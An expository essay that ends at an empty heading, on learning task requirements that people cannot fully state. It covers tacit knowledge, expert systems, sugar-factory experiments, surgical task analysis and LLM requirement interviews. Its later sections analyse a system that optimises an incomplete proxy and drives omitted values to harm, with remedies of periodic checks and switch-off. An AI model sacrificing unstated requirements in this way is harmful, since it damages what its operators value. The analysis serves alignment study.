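# Learning task requirements that people cannot fully state

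## Stated specifications and unstated requirements

The instructions one person gives another usually cover only part of what a task requires. Someone who asks a neighbour to water the plants for a week doesn't mention locking the door afterwards. The neighbour locks it anyway, because both know from living in houses that this is expected. A machine that acts only on the instructions lacks this background and can water every plant on schedule but leave the door unlocked all week. The problem is how a system can learn what a task requires when the people who do it well cannot fully state its requirements.

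The problem grows as people hand over a wider range of tasks. A thermostat only has to keep a room at a set temperature. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, often using software tools, may edit files, send messages and spend money to complete a single request. Each of those actions comes with rules that the user did not state.

### The basic terms

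The *operator* is the person who does or supervises the task and whose purposes the system should serve. In a school kitchen, this is the head cook. A *requirement* is a condition that the result or the conduct of the task must meet, whether or not anyone has stated it. For example, the soup must be hot, and the knife that cut the raw chicken must not touch the salad. The *specification* consists of the requirements that someone has stated, in words, code, logic or a numerical objective. The cook's recipe card is a specification. An *incomplete specification* leaves out at least one requirement, so a newcomer could follow it exactly and still do something wrong. Even if everything on the recipe card is correct, it probably doesn't mention the chicken knife.

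A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the operator's actions in them. A video of the cook making soup is a demonstration if it shows the pot as well as the cook's hands, so that it records both the soup starting to boil over and the cook lowering the flame. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. "If the soup is about to boil over, lower the flame; otherwise leave it" is a policy, and a cook who adds pepper on about half of all days follows a policy that uses probabilities. A demonstration covers only the situations that came up during the recording, while a policy must also cover the ones that didn't.

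A *reward function* gives situations or actions a numerical score, which engineers build a system to maximise. If the school paid its kitchen staff by the number of meals served per hour, that count would work as a reward function. A *constraint* rules out certain actions or situations, however much reward they would bring. For example, staff must not serve peanuts to a child with a peanut allergy, even if doing so would let them serve more meals. If the school instead deducted a hundred meals from the score for each breach, staff could still raise their score by breaking the rule whenever that saved enough time to serve more than a hundred extra meals.

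### A cart with three routes

Suppose a motorised cart carries parts from a store to an assembly line, and its operators have told it to bring the parts as fast as possible. Route A takes 4 minutes and passes a fire door. Route B takes 6 minutes, and route C takes 9. When the operators drive the cart themselves, they always take B, and nobody has said why.

The instruction is the specification, and an engineer could easily turn it into a reward function that gives a higher score for fewer minutes. Route A would score highest. The operators' own trips are demonstrations, and the simplest policy that fits them is "take B". An unstated requirement may explain the difference. Perhaps carts must keep away from the fire door, or perhaps B passes a desk where somebody has to sign for the parts. Or there may be no requirement, and everyone has copied a first driver who learned the job before route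 A opened. All three explanations fit every trip so far, but they lead to different choices when a delivery blocks route B. The cart should then take C if the reason is the fire door and A if the reason is old habit. If the reason is the signature, neither route will do.

The remedy for a missing requirement depends on why the operator left it out. The operator may not have thought of it, may act on it without being able to put it into words, or may not have decided on it because the case has never come up.

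### Requirements that do not come to mind

Operators could easily state much of what they fail to mention. A driver who is asked "why not A?" may answer at once that the fire inspector complained last spring. The remedy is prompting, which means showing the operator a concrete case or a proposed result and asking what is wrong with it.

Some of the best early evidence comes from expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement using many if-then rules. John McDermott (1980), in *R1*, described one that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its VAX-11/780 computers. The program, R1, checked each order for missing components and worked out where every part should go. Nobody had written down much of the knowledge this required, and the experts found it strange to be asked how much of it they had. When McDermott asked them to describe the task, they gave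 a sparse but reliable outline of its subtasks and their order. They also had much detailed knowledge about which parts could go where and under what conditions, which accounted for four out of five of the rules McDermott eventually drew from them.

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's later history of the project, describes how the detail emerged. Two manuals and some conversations with one engineer were enough for a first version with about 250 rules, which configured simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed, then ran it on more orders and showed the output to experts. Whenever an expert found a mistake, the two discussed it, typically producing one rule to correct the mistake and several more for situations the expert associated with it. After five months, there were about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special situations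 had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

The experts readily stated those 500 extra rules once they had a faulty configuration to look at. They had not done so earlier because outlining the task gave them no occasion to. Even after the five months, six experts who reviewed R1's configurations for 50 recent orders found 12 more mistakes, all easy to fix.

### Requirements that operators cannot put into words

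Prompting works less well where the operator's knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that the operator acts on it but cannot readily state it. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a philosopher who held that all knowledge rests on a tacit base. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard illustration is the cyclist, who may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how one keeps one's balance. A wrong idea is more of a problem for anyone who designs a system from interviews, because the operator will offer it in good faith instead of admitting that they cannot explain the skill.

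Polanyi's explanation is based on two kinds of awareness. A skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts, such as small muscular movements, without attending to them. The two kinds of awareness largely exclude each other, so a batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses. Asking operators to report the parts of a skill while they use it therefore risks disrupting the performance being studied.

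Recognition works in a similar way. Polanyi noted that the British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and that the result still served only as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. In a laboratory experiment, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables but could not identify those syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but had accepted it by 1960.

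Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, pressed the point further with the physics of the bicycle. To correct a lean of angle *a* at speed *v*, the rider must steer towards the side of the lean, along a curve whose radius *r* obeys

*r* ∝ *v*² / *a*

so that a faster bicycle needs a wider curve and a steeper lean a tighter one. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. Polanyi gave the same treatment to a driving manual: a person who has learned it by heart still has to connect its words with pedals and roads, and the manual cannot do that part. The conclusion was sweeping: "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable."

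The examples show only that a person can follow a rule without being able to state it, not that there is no rule to state. An engineer could build the formula for the curve into a machine that balances a bicycle without any tacit knowledge. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but held that such studies always stay incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of combining the movements. Whether or not he was right, operators describe their tacit knowledge poorly, so their conduct is a better source than their account.

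The remedy here is to record what operators do and work out what their behaviour implies. Human trades have long relied on this kind of observation. Medical students learn to recognise diseases at the bedside, under a teacher, because a list of symptoms does not teach them to see one. Polanyi considered the objection that if such knowledge can be taught, it can be told. He replied that the pupil discovers, by an effort of intelligence, something the teacher could not say. A system that learns from demonstrations must also discover what was not stated, which it does by statistical inference. Learning by observation has a limitation, though. Watching the cart drivers establishes that they avoid route A, but not why.

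In practice it is hard to know in advance whether a requirement is tacit or the operator has merely forgotten to mention it. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) argued that much of an expert's knowledge is tacit and stays private because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to share it. As he put it, the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." But Feigenbaum also reported that patient analysis could uncover this knowledge if the expert worked through a large number of specific problems.

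One example is PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Engineers worked with a lung specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco on 100 cases, chosen to span the range of disease, and extracted 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. They added rules as they went and ran the program on more cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. On 150 new cases, the finished program agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the diagnoses had to match. The project took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

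This knowledge took little effort to obtain, although the expert supposedly could not share it, which suggests that people sometimes seem unable to state what they know only because they haven't been prompted well. The task was narrow, though, with measured inputs and a fairly standard form of report. Builders of larger expert systems came to see extracting rules from experts as the main bottleneck, and experiments on what operators can report have since measured how much an interview misses.

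### Cases that operators have not decided

Sometimes people leave a requirement unstated because they have not formed one. For example, parents tell a babysitter that bedtime is eight o'clock, and at ten to eight a grandmother calls from abroad wanting to talk to the children. The parents have never thought about this situation, so they had no rule to mention, not even a tacit one.

Observation and advance prompting don't help much with a case the operator has never faced. If route B has always been open, no recording shows the operator choosing between A and C. An operator prompted in advance will often give an answer, but may make it up on the spot, about a situation they can only half imagine, and may disown it when the real case arises. It is better to ask when the case arises, with its details in view. However, this causes an interruption and requires somebody within reach to answer,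 so a cart that stops at a blocked corridor at three in the morning may wait a long time.

Remembering a requirement is also hard to distinguish from deciding on one. When PUFF's specialist rejected a diagnosis that followed from the specialist's own rules, the specialist may have been recalling an old requirement or forming a new one. Operators can also leave a requirement unstated for different reasons. A senior driver may remember the inspector's complaint while newer drivers know only that they should take B, so the answer depends on which driver is asked.

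### Wiener's warning

People have always given each other incomplete instructions and mostly got by. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained why this is more dangerous with machines. He argued that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, we should expect unsatisfactory results. He had in mind programs that learned to play draughts and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such a program may act faster than anyone can follow. If people cannot effectively interfere once it has started, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want, and not something that only resembles it.

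The warning, then, applies only when people cannot step in. Speed is one cause of that, but Wiener's examples include others. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had time to stop production on any day of those six months but lacked the information that would have shown why it was necessary. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because they can no longer sense their body's position.

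The cart is slow, and anyone on the factory floor can press its stop button. But suppose there is an unstated requirement to keep the fire door shut, and every trip along route A nudges it open. The parts arrive in 4 minutes, so delivery times look excellent, and until there is a fire, nobody sees a reason to press the button.

Wiener's advice makes the person who states the purpose responsible for stating it completely. Nobody can do that if some requirements are hard to put into words and others do not exist until the case comes up. Feigenbaum described a different ambition in a passage first written in 1974. At one end of a spectrum, the user tells the computer exactly how to do the job. At the other, the user says only what he wants, with some vagueness and even error, and the program uses knowledge of the user's world to work out the intent and fill in the rest. This requires less of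 the user but adds a new risk, because the program may guess wrong. A cart that attributes the preference for B to habit will go past the fire door, as will one that follows the instruction to the letter.

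## Asking operators what the task requires

The quickest way to find out why the cart drivers avoid route A is to ask them. The builders of R1 and PUFF collected hundreds of rules by questioning experts, but they couldn't tell how much the experts had left out, because nobody had a complete list of what configuring a computer or diagnosing a lung disease requires. An experimenter who invents the task has such a list, so psychologists have taught people to run small artificial systems, then compared their performance with what they could say about the task.

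### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. The player sees the latest output and decides how many workers to employ next. The work force *W* counts hundreds of workers and the output *P* counts thousands of tons, and both run from 1 to 12. The output at step *t* is

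*P*(*t*) = 2*W*(*t*) − *P*(*t*−1)

The program replaces any result below 1 with 1 and any result above 12 with 12. On about two-thirds of the steps, it also shifts the output up or down by one unit at random. The player must bring the output to 9 and keep it there, though the experimenters also count 8 and 10 as on target.

Suppose the last output was 6. Employing 7 units of workers gives 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, and 8 units gives 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. Both count as on target. Output can't be exactly 9 without a random shift, because doubling a whole number and subtracting 6 always gives an even number. A player who has just got 8 with 7 units will naturally want to stay at 7, but that returns output to 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. Anyone who knew the equation would instead follow one short rule and choose a work force about halfway between the last output and 9.

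Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Explaining the principles to them helped them answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control. Dienes and Berry (1997) recount in their review *Implicit learning* that when the experimenters asked players how they did it, many left the answer blank, saying they were "unable to put it into words". Others described only what every player does, writing that they had been "increasing and decreasing the work force to change the sugar level".

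Players who received the explanation and also talked aloud while they worked did control the factory better, although talking aloud had no effect by itself.

Better controllers tended to give worse answers, which was the most discouraging result for an interviewer. Berry and Broadbent calculated ten correlations between control and answers, on a scale where −1 means that one always falls as the other rises and 0 means no relation. Nine were negative, and the average was −0.31, though only one of the ten was statistically significant on its own. Broadbent and others came to suspect that people have two competing ways of learning, one that they can report and one that they cannot, which would make the best operators the least useful to interview.

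### Why good controllers may know fewer answers

Berry later helped develop a more ordinary explanation. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) pointed out that a typical question gives an output and a new work force, and the person must predict the next output. There are 12 × 12 = 144 such combinations. A good controller soon settles near the target and sees few of them, while a bad controller moves across the whole range and sees many. The bad controller does better on the questionnaire because more of the questions are familiar.

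They tested this on 38 students, each of whom ran the factory for two blocks of 30 steps. In the second block, students who met more combinations were on target less often (correlation −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between control and answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. A statistical analysis then separated 10 students who had learned both to control the factory and to answer the questions, or neither, from the other 28. Among the 28, the correlation between control and answers was −0.73. That figure is somewhat suspect because the analysis used those same two scores to form the groups. But it did not use the number of combinations, which among the 28 still correlated with both control (−0.67) and answers (0.64).

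Seeing more of the system helps people answer questions about it only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 81 students, some had a new target in each block and so saw more combinations, about 40 compared with 31 for those whose target stayed the same. Yet they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. Buchner and colleagues suggested that these students had seen too many combinations to remember them well.

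Players may have no general rule to report. In an experiment that Dienes and Berry describe, Marescaux, Luc and Karnas asked players what they would do next in a given situation, such as an output of 8,000 tons after employing 400 workers. Players did best when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised, and poorly when the experimenters had made up the situation. This is consistent with players remembering what worked in each situation, as in a lookup table, without knowing why. Marescaux (1997) concluded in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* that knowledge of the factory seems accessible to consciousness after all, and that there was little evidence for the strong split psychologists had proposed.

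An interviewer can ask a cart driver what they did the last time a delivery blocked their route, rather than how they choose a route, since the driver may not have a general rule. Each answer can be recorded in a table, and once there are enough entries, somebody else can look for the rule.

The sugar factory is also a poor model of expertise, because the students who ran it may have had little skill to describe. Buchner and colleagues simulated players who always employed 900 workers, simply because the target was 9,000 tons. The simulated players were on target in 10.3 of 30 steps on average, whereas the students managed 7.6 in their first block and about 9 in their second.

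### Whether skilled operators can instruct others

An operator may do badly on a questionnaire and still be able to tell a newcomer what to do. In a 1989 study reviewed by Dienes and Berry, Stanley and colleagues stopped players after every 10 steps and asked them for complete instructions. Other people then ran the system from transcripts of those instructions. The instructions helped only if the player had given them about 40 steps after their own control suddenly improved. Players could eventually explain how to control the system, but only some time after they had learned to do it.

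McGeorge and Burton turned players' instructions into computer programs where they could, instead of giving them to newcomers. Only about a third of the players had given rules that worked at least as well as the players themselves. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry found a similar gap in a different task, in which people studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then judged whether new strings followed them too. People were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rules they described afterwards gave the right answer 53 per cent of the time when the researchers applied them.

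These people were all beginners with about an hour of practice. Long experience may close the gap by giving operators time to find words for what they do, or widen it by making the task so automatic that they no longer notice its steps. Studies of surgeons suggest that experience widens the gap.

### Cognitive task analysis

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for breaking a skilled performance down into its actions, its decisions and the conditions that govern each decision. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, applied one to open cricothyrotomy, an operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. They worked with six trauma surgeons, as follows:

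1. An analyst interviews each surgeon separately about the goal, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, and the main steps. The questions then cover each action and decision, including when to choose each alternative, and the standard the result must meet.
2. The analyst writes up each interview as a procedure, which the surgeon corrects.
3. The analyst merges the corrected versions into one document, and all the surgeons review it.
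4. The analyst picks out the decision points, combines them with the actions into a checklist, and sends it to the surgeons for a final check.

Merging the accounts matters because one surgeon may mention a step that another leaves out. Researchers can also measure an ordinary explanation against the merged list.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) asked three surgeons what is required to perform a colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They first filmed the surgeons teaching the procedure to junior doctors, with instructions to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The surgeons could then describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. Finally, an interviewer who had reviewed the recordings questioned each surgeon about their thinking. The researchers used the interviews to list 26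 essential steps and 16 decisions (the paper also gives 14), then scored what each surgeon had said while teaching against that list.

| Surgeon | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, but even the best of them left out more than half of the decisions, such as how hard it is safe to push.

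*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar comparison for cricothyrotomy, again with three surgeons teaching. Three more surgeons helped build the 46-item list. While teaching, the first three left out on average 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. In the interviews that followed, the surgeons described 44 per cent of the items before prompting and 66 per cent with it.

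The surgeons can't have left things out mainly to avoid overloading a learner, because they did little better in an interview, with no learner present, until the interviewer prompted them. The percentages could be quite different with other surgeons, since only three taught in each study. They may also understate how much surgeons leave out, because both lists came from interviews and so lack any step that none of the surgeons could put into words.

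The recovered steps seem to help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a normal course in cricothyrotomy or one based on their analysis. The 12 who took the new course scored 17.75 out of 19 performing the procedure on a model, and the other 14 scored 15.14. Written tests showed no significant difference between the groups. The raters did not know who had taken which course, but the new course had an advantage because its practice materials came from the procedural checklist and the researchers scored the performance on that kind of checklist. Its instructor was also one of the six surgeons who had supplied the knowledge.

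Sullivan and colleagues estimate that the method takes 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise that a trained analyst captures. That may be worthwhile for an operation that a hospital teaches every year, but hardly for a request that someone types to an AI agent once.

### How far to trust self-reports

Besides leaving things out, people may confidently give a wrong answer. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.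 Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation offer a plausible theory of why someone would make such a choice, much as an onlooker would. A cart driver who says that B is "safer" may be doing the same.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that whether people can report their thinking accurately depends on what they are asked and when. People can report what they are currently attending to, because it is still in short-term memory, and saying it aloud need not change how they do the task, though it may slow them down. Asking them afterwards why they did something invites them to make up an explanation. The shoppers had to explain an influence they had probably never attended to, so their failure is weak evidence about reports people make during a task.

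The sugar factory results partly fit this defence, because talking aloud did not by itself change how well people controlled the factory. But Ericsson and Simon also accepted that as a skill becomes automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through attention and so drop out of reports. On either view, it would be expected that surgeons who thought aloud still left out half of the procedure. Their omissions are not a clean test, because they were teaching junior doctors, which involves selecting and explaining, whereas thinking aloud only involves saying what is already in mind.

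Given this dispute, interviewers do better to ask drivers "What are you looking at now?" at the junction than "Why do you always take B?" over lunch. An answer to the second question may still be useful, but only as a hypothesis to check against what the drivers do.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model can interview people without a trained analyst. The idea of having one question the user before it starts a task goes back to Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The interview transcript then serves as the specification. Their aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over users:

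*α* · *C*(*s*) + *β* · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

Here *s* is the specification the interview produces, and *C*(*s*) is the effort it takes from the user, measured for example in words typed. *A* is the average gap between the user's judgements, *f*, and the judgements *f̂*(*s*) that the model makes after reading the specification. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each part matters. A long interview that leaves no gap can therefore be worse than three questions that leave a small one.

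Li and colleagues tried this with 388 participants, asking each about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or made-up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. The participants then judged new cases, and the model predicted their answers. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, though the result for stealing bread was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

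For email addresses, giving the model the paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than giving it no information about the user. This may be due to chance, but some people had also written rules they did not hold. One sincerely wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so a single example was enough to show that the rule was wrong.

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has been on interviews about software. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o interview people about systems they wanted built. At first it waited for instructions. When the researchers told it to take the lead, it sometimes asked too many questions at once, so they limited it to one or two at a time. In 33 interviews with simulated clients, it made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do and drew out up to 73.7 per cent of the requirements.

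Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, found much weaker results on a harder measure. They wrote a brief request for each of 101 websites and withheld details that the builder would need. GPT-5.1 played the client and used those details to answer questions from seven interviewing models. The best interviewer uncovered 32 per cent of the withheld details. The models did moderately well on how a site should behave and what it should contain, but uncovered almost nothing about visual style. Prompting them to reason step by step shortened the interviews but did not reliably uncover more details. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because Korn and colleagues counted all of a client's requirements, while Jin, Jin and colleagues counted only those missing from the opening request, which is closer to the problem of unstated requirements.

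*From Chat to Interview* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to models asking generic questions early in an interview, and proposes guiding them with structured interviewing experience. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), people do the interviewing, and a model reads the transcripts and proposes requirements that nobody stated. Experts in the field thought that, on average, 75 per cent of these could usefully automate work or save time. A useful feature may not be a task requirement, but a concrete proposal gives the operator something to reject, as R1's faulty configurations did.

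### Which requirements asking can recover

Nearly all of these techniques work best when the operator knows the requirement but hasn't thought to mention it. The prompts in a cognitive task analysis are meant to draw out such requirements, and a model's open questions mostly uncover the same kind. Jin and colleagues tested only this case, because their simulated client had every hidden requirement in writing. Human operators have no such list, so a model could score quite differently with them.

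Operators need made-up examples to settle cases they have not decided, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4 generate them. A user who has never thought about ".edu" addresses has to decide how to treat one when shown an example. Users who had talked to the model later judged the test cases much as users who had written paragraphs did, which suggests that the model's questions had little influence on their preferences. An interview before the task can only cover cases the model generates, so some questions have to wait until the task is under way.

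Asking works least well for tacit requirements. Questions about specific past situations can reveal what an operator would do, even if the operator cannot say why. When operators think aloud as they work, they can also report whatever they still consciously notice. The rest has to be learned from recordings of operators at work.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares a guide based on expert interviews with one based on recorded tutoring. Other researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and written a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 recorded exchanges, with replies from novices and experts, and had it write its own guide. They then asked 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths to answer pupils' mistakes, with one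 of several guides or none, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview guide reduced the gap to 0.43 points. With the guide from the recordings, novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The model's guide had a clear advantage over the interview guide on caring but not on usefulness. The tutors had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but the interview guide listed it among ten options at each of two steps, while the model's guide made it a separate step. When the researchers restricted the model to three steps, like the interview guide, its guide did no better (a gap of 0.46). The tutors could evidently say that encouragement was an option, but their guide didn't convey, as the model's longer guide did, that a novice should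 offer it nearly every time.

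## Judging whether a written specification can be relied on

Even a good interview with the cart drivers produces a written specification, such as a list of rules or a reward function, that probably has gaps, since even surgeons whose colleagues admired their teaching left out most of their decisions. Engineers still have good reasons to want a written specification, and in some settings the gaps do little harm.

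### The case for writing requirements down

Verification means checking whether a system meets a set of requirements, so it is impossible without them. For this reason, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that current safety certification also requires a correct and complete specification before a system starts operating.

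A written specification also helps settle who is at fault. Suppose the cart damages the fire door and the factory blames the manufacturer. If the contract requires carts to keep away from the door, the manufacturer has to pay. If the cart learned only from recordings of drivers, the two sides can argue indefinitely about what a driver would have done.

The most exact kind of specification is a formal one, written in mathematical logic. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe temporal logics, which add symbols for time. If the parts must arrive within 10 minutes and the cart must avoid the fire door, the specification is

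◇[0,10] *at the line* ∧ □[0,10] ¬ *at the fire door*

The diamond means "at some moment in these 10 minutes", the square means "at every moment in them", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Route A fails because it passes the door. Routes B and C, which take 6 and 9 minutes, satisfy the formula. In a large factory with many carts, a program called a model checker can test a formula like this against every sequence of events that a mathematical model of the factory allows.

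The result is only as reliable as the formula and the model. For example, if the drivers take route B because somebody there has to sign for the parts, a cart that takes route C satisfies the formula but delivers parts that nobody has signed for.

### Requirements that seem too obvious to write

Leahy and colleagues want complete requirements but admit that it is very difficult to formulate what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) describe an employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot. The employer could describe the actions (where to sweep), the dirt to remove or how the floor should look afterwards. None of these descriptions covers unplugging a lamp that is in the way, or how much risk to take with a fragile ornament. Customers of a robot that parks cars would want to know whether it will notice a child left on the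 back seat or a pet asleep under the car.

The law often leaves such matters to judgement. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and an examiner decides during the driving test whether a learner does. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, tried to replace the phrase with five rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind", and defined terms such as the minimum safe distance mathematically. Critics objected that the rules are designed to stop the car from causing accidents, when it should also avoid accidents that others cause. The researchers had changed the requirement slightly in making it precise, but the precision also let critics find this fault, which would have been hard to find in "reasonable care".

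Formalising a whole body of rules is a much larger job. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project on unmanned aircraft that started from the British Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words long, and formalised three short passages. One of them requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Language models can now do much of the translation into logic, but somebody still has to decide which reading of an ambiguous passage is correct.

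Most developers seem to write their requirements in ordinary language. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 38 people described 58 autonomous components they had worked on. The developers used natural language more than twice as often as any formal notation. For 53 per cent of the components, they specified requirements in the same way as for ordinary software. They had reason to be cautious, because 45 per cent of those who answered a question about safety said that a failure of their system could be hazardous or catastrophic. The answers date from April to June 2019, when only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning, so practice may have changed considerably.

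### What happens to values that the objective leaves out

A gap in a specification becomes dangerous when the system can gain something by sacrificing what the specification omits. Otherwise, the gap may not matter. For example, a cart with no instructions about wall colour will leave the walls alone because it gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose a factory has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends *x* hours on fast deliveries and *y* hours on keeping the corridors safe, so *x* + *y* = 100. The managers value the result at

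*U* = √*x* + √*y*

The square roots mean each extra hour on either activity is worth less than the one before. The managers tell a scheduling system only about deliveries, so the system keeps moving hours from *y* to *x*.

| Hours on deliveries (*x*) | Hours on safety (*y*) | Value to the managers (*U*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the incomplete objective works well, because the factory had been neglecting deliveries. After 50 hours, each further hour does more harm than good, though the managers remain better off than at the start until *x* passes 90. Anyone who tested the system only briefly would conclude that the objective was fine.

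In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about this problem. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources, which the model represents by a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 on the state of the world *s*. The person gives a robot a substitute objective, or proxy, that mentions only *J* < *L* of the attributes. The robot then raises the proxy's score step by step, either until it reaches the highest possible score or without limit.

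If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from that attribute and use it to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is one:

1. For any level of value, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
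2. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually lowers the person's true value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

The factory example shows the mechanism but not the full theorem. Its value never drops below 10, because safety hours can't go below zero and zero hours contribute nothing. If the managers' value were ln *x* + ln *y* instead, it would fall without limit as *y* approached zero, which is closer to a factory where one fire can destroy everything.

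Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

The theorem's implications for real systems are less certain, a concern raised by reviewers at NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper. The theorem sets no limit on when the harm occurs, so it could come after a day or a century. It also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources and that the robot fully optimises its proxy. A system that stops at *x* = 60 because it schedules poorly never reaches the harmful part of the table.

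### Remedies within the model

One remedy is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real improvement. But in the factory, all 100 hours are already in use, so keeping *y* at 90 would also keep *x* at 10. The managers would avoid harm but gain nothing from the system. The remedy is also hard to apply when nobody has a list of the unmentioned attributes.

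The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at fixed intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could do great damage before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces attributes the proxy leaves out only as far as it needs to raise the proxy's value.

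The person should then put into the proxy whatever currently has the highest *sensitivity*, which is the value of a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources it uses. In the factory, the sensitivity of *x* is 1/(2√*x*) and that of *y* is 1/(2√*y*). At the start, sensitivity is about 0.16 for deliveries and 0.05 for safety, so the managers are right to ask for faster deliveries. At 50 hours each, the two sensitivities are equal, and the managers should stop the system. Improvement is guaranteed up to that point, provided the robot does not change the world too quickly between checks.

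Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, under somewhat stronger assumptions. But to update the proxy, the person must know at each check which attribute matters most. An operator who cannot put a requirement into words may still notice at a check that something has gone wrong. But if the missing requirement shows up only in a fire, regular checks will not help much.

### Experts who write reward functions

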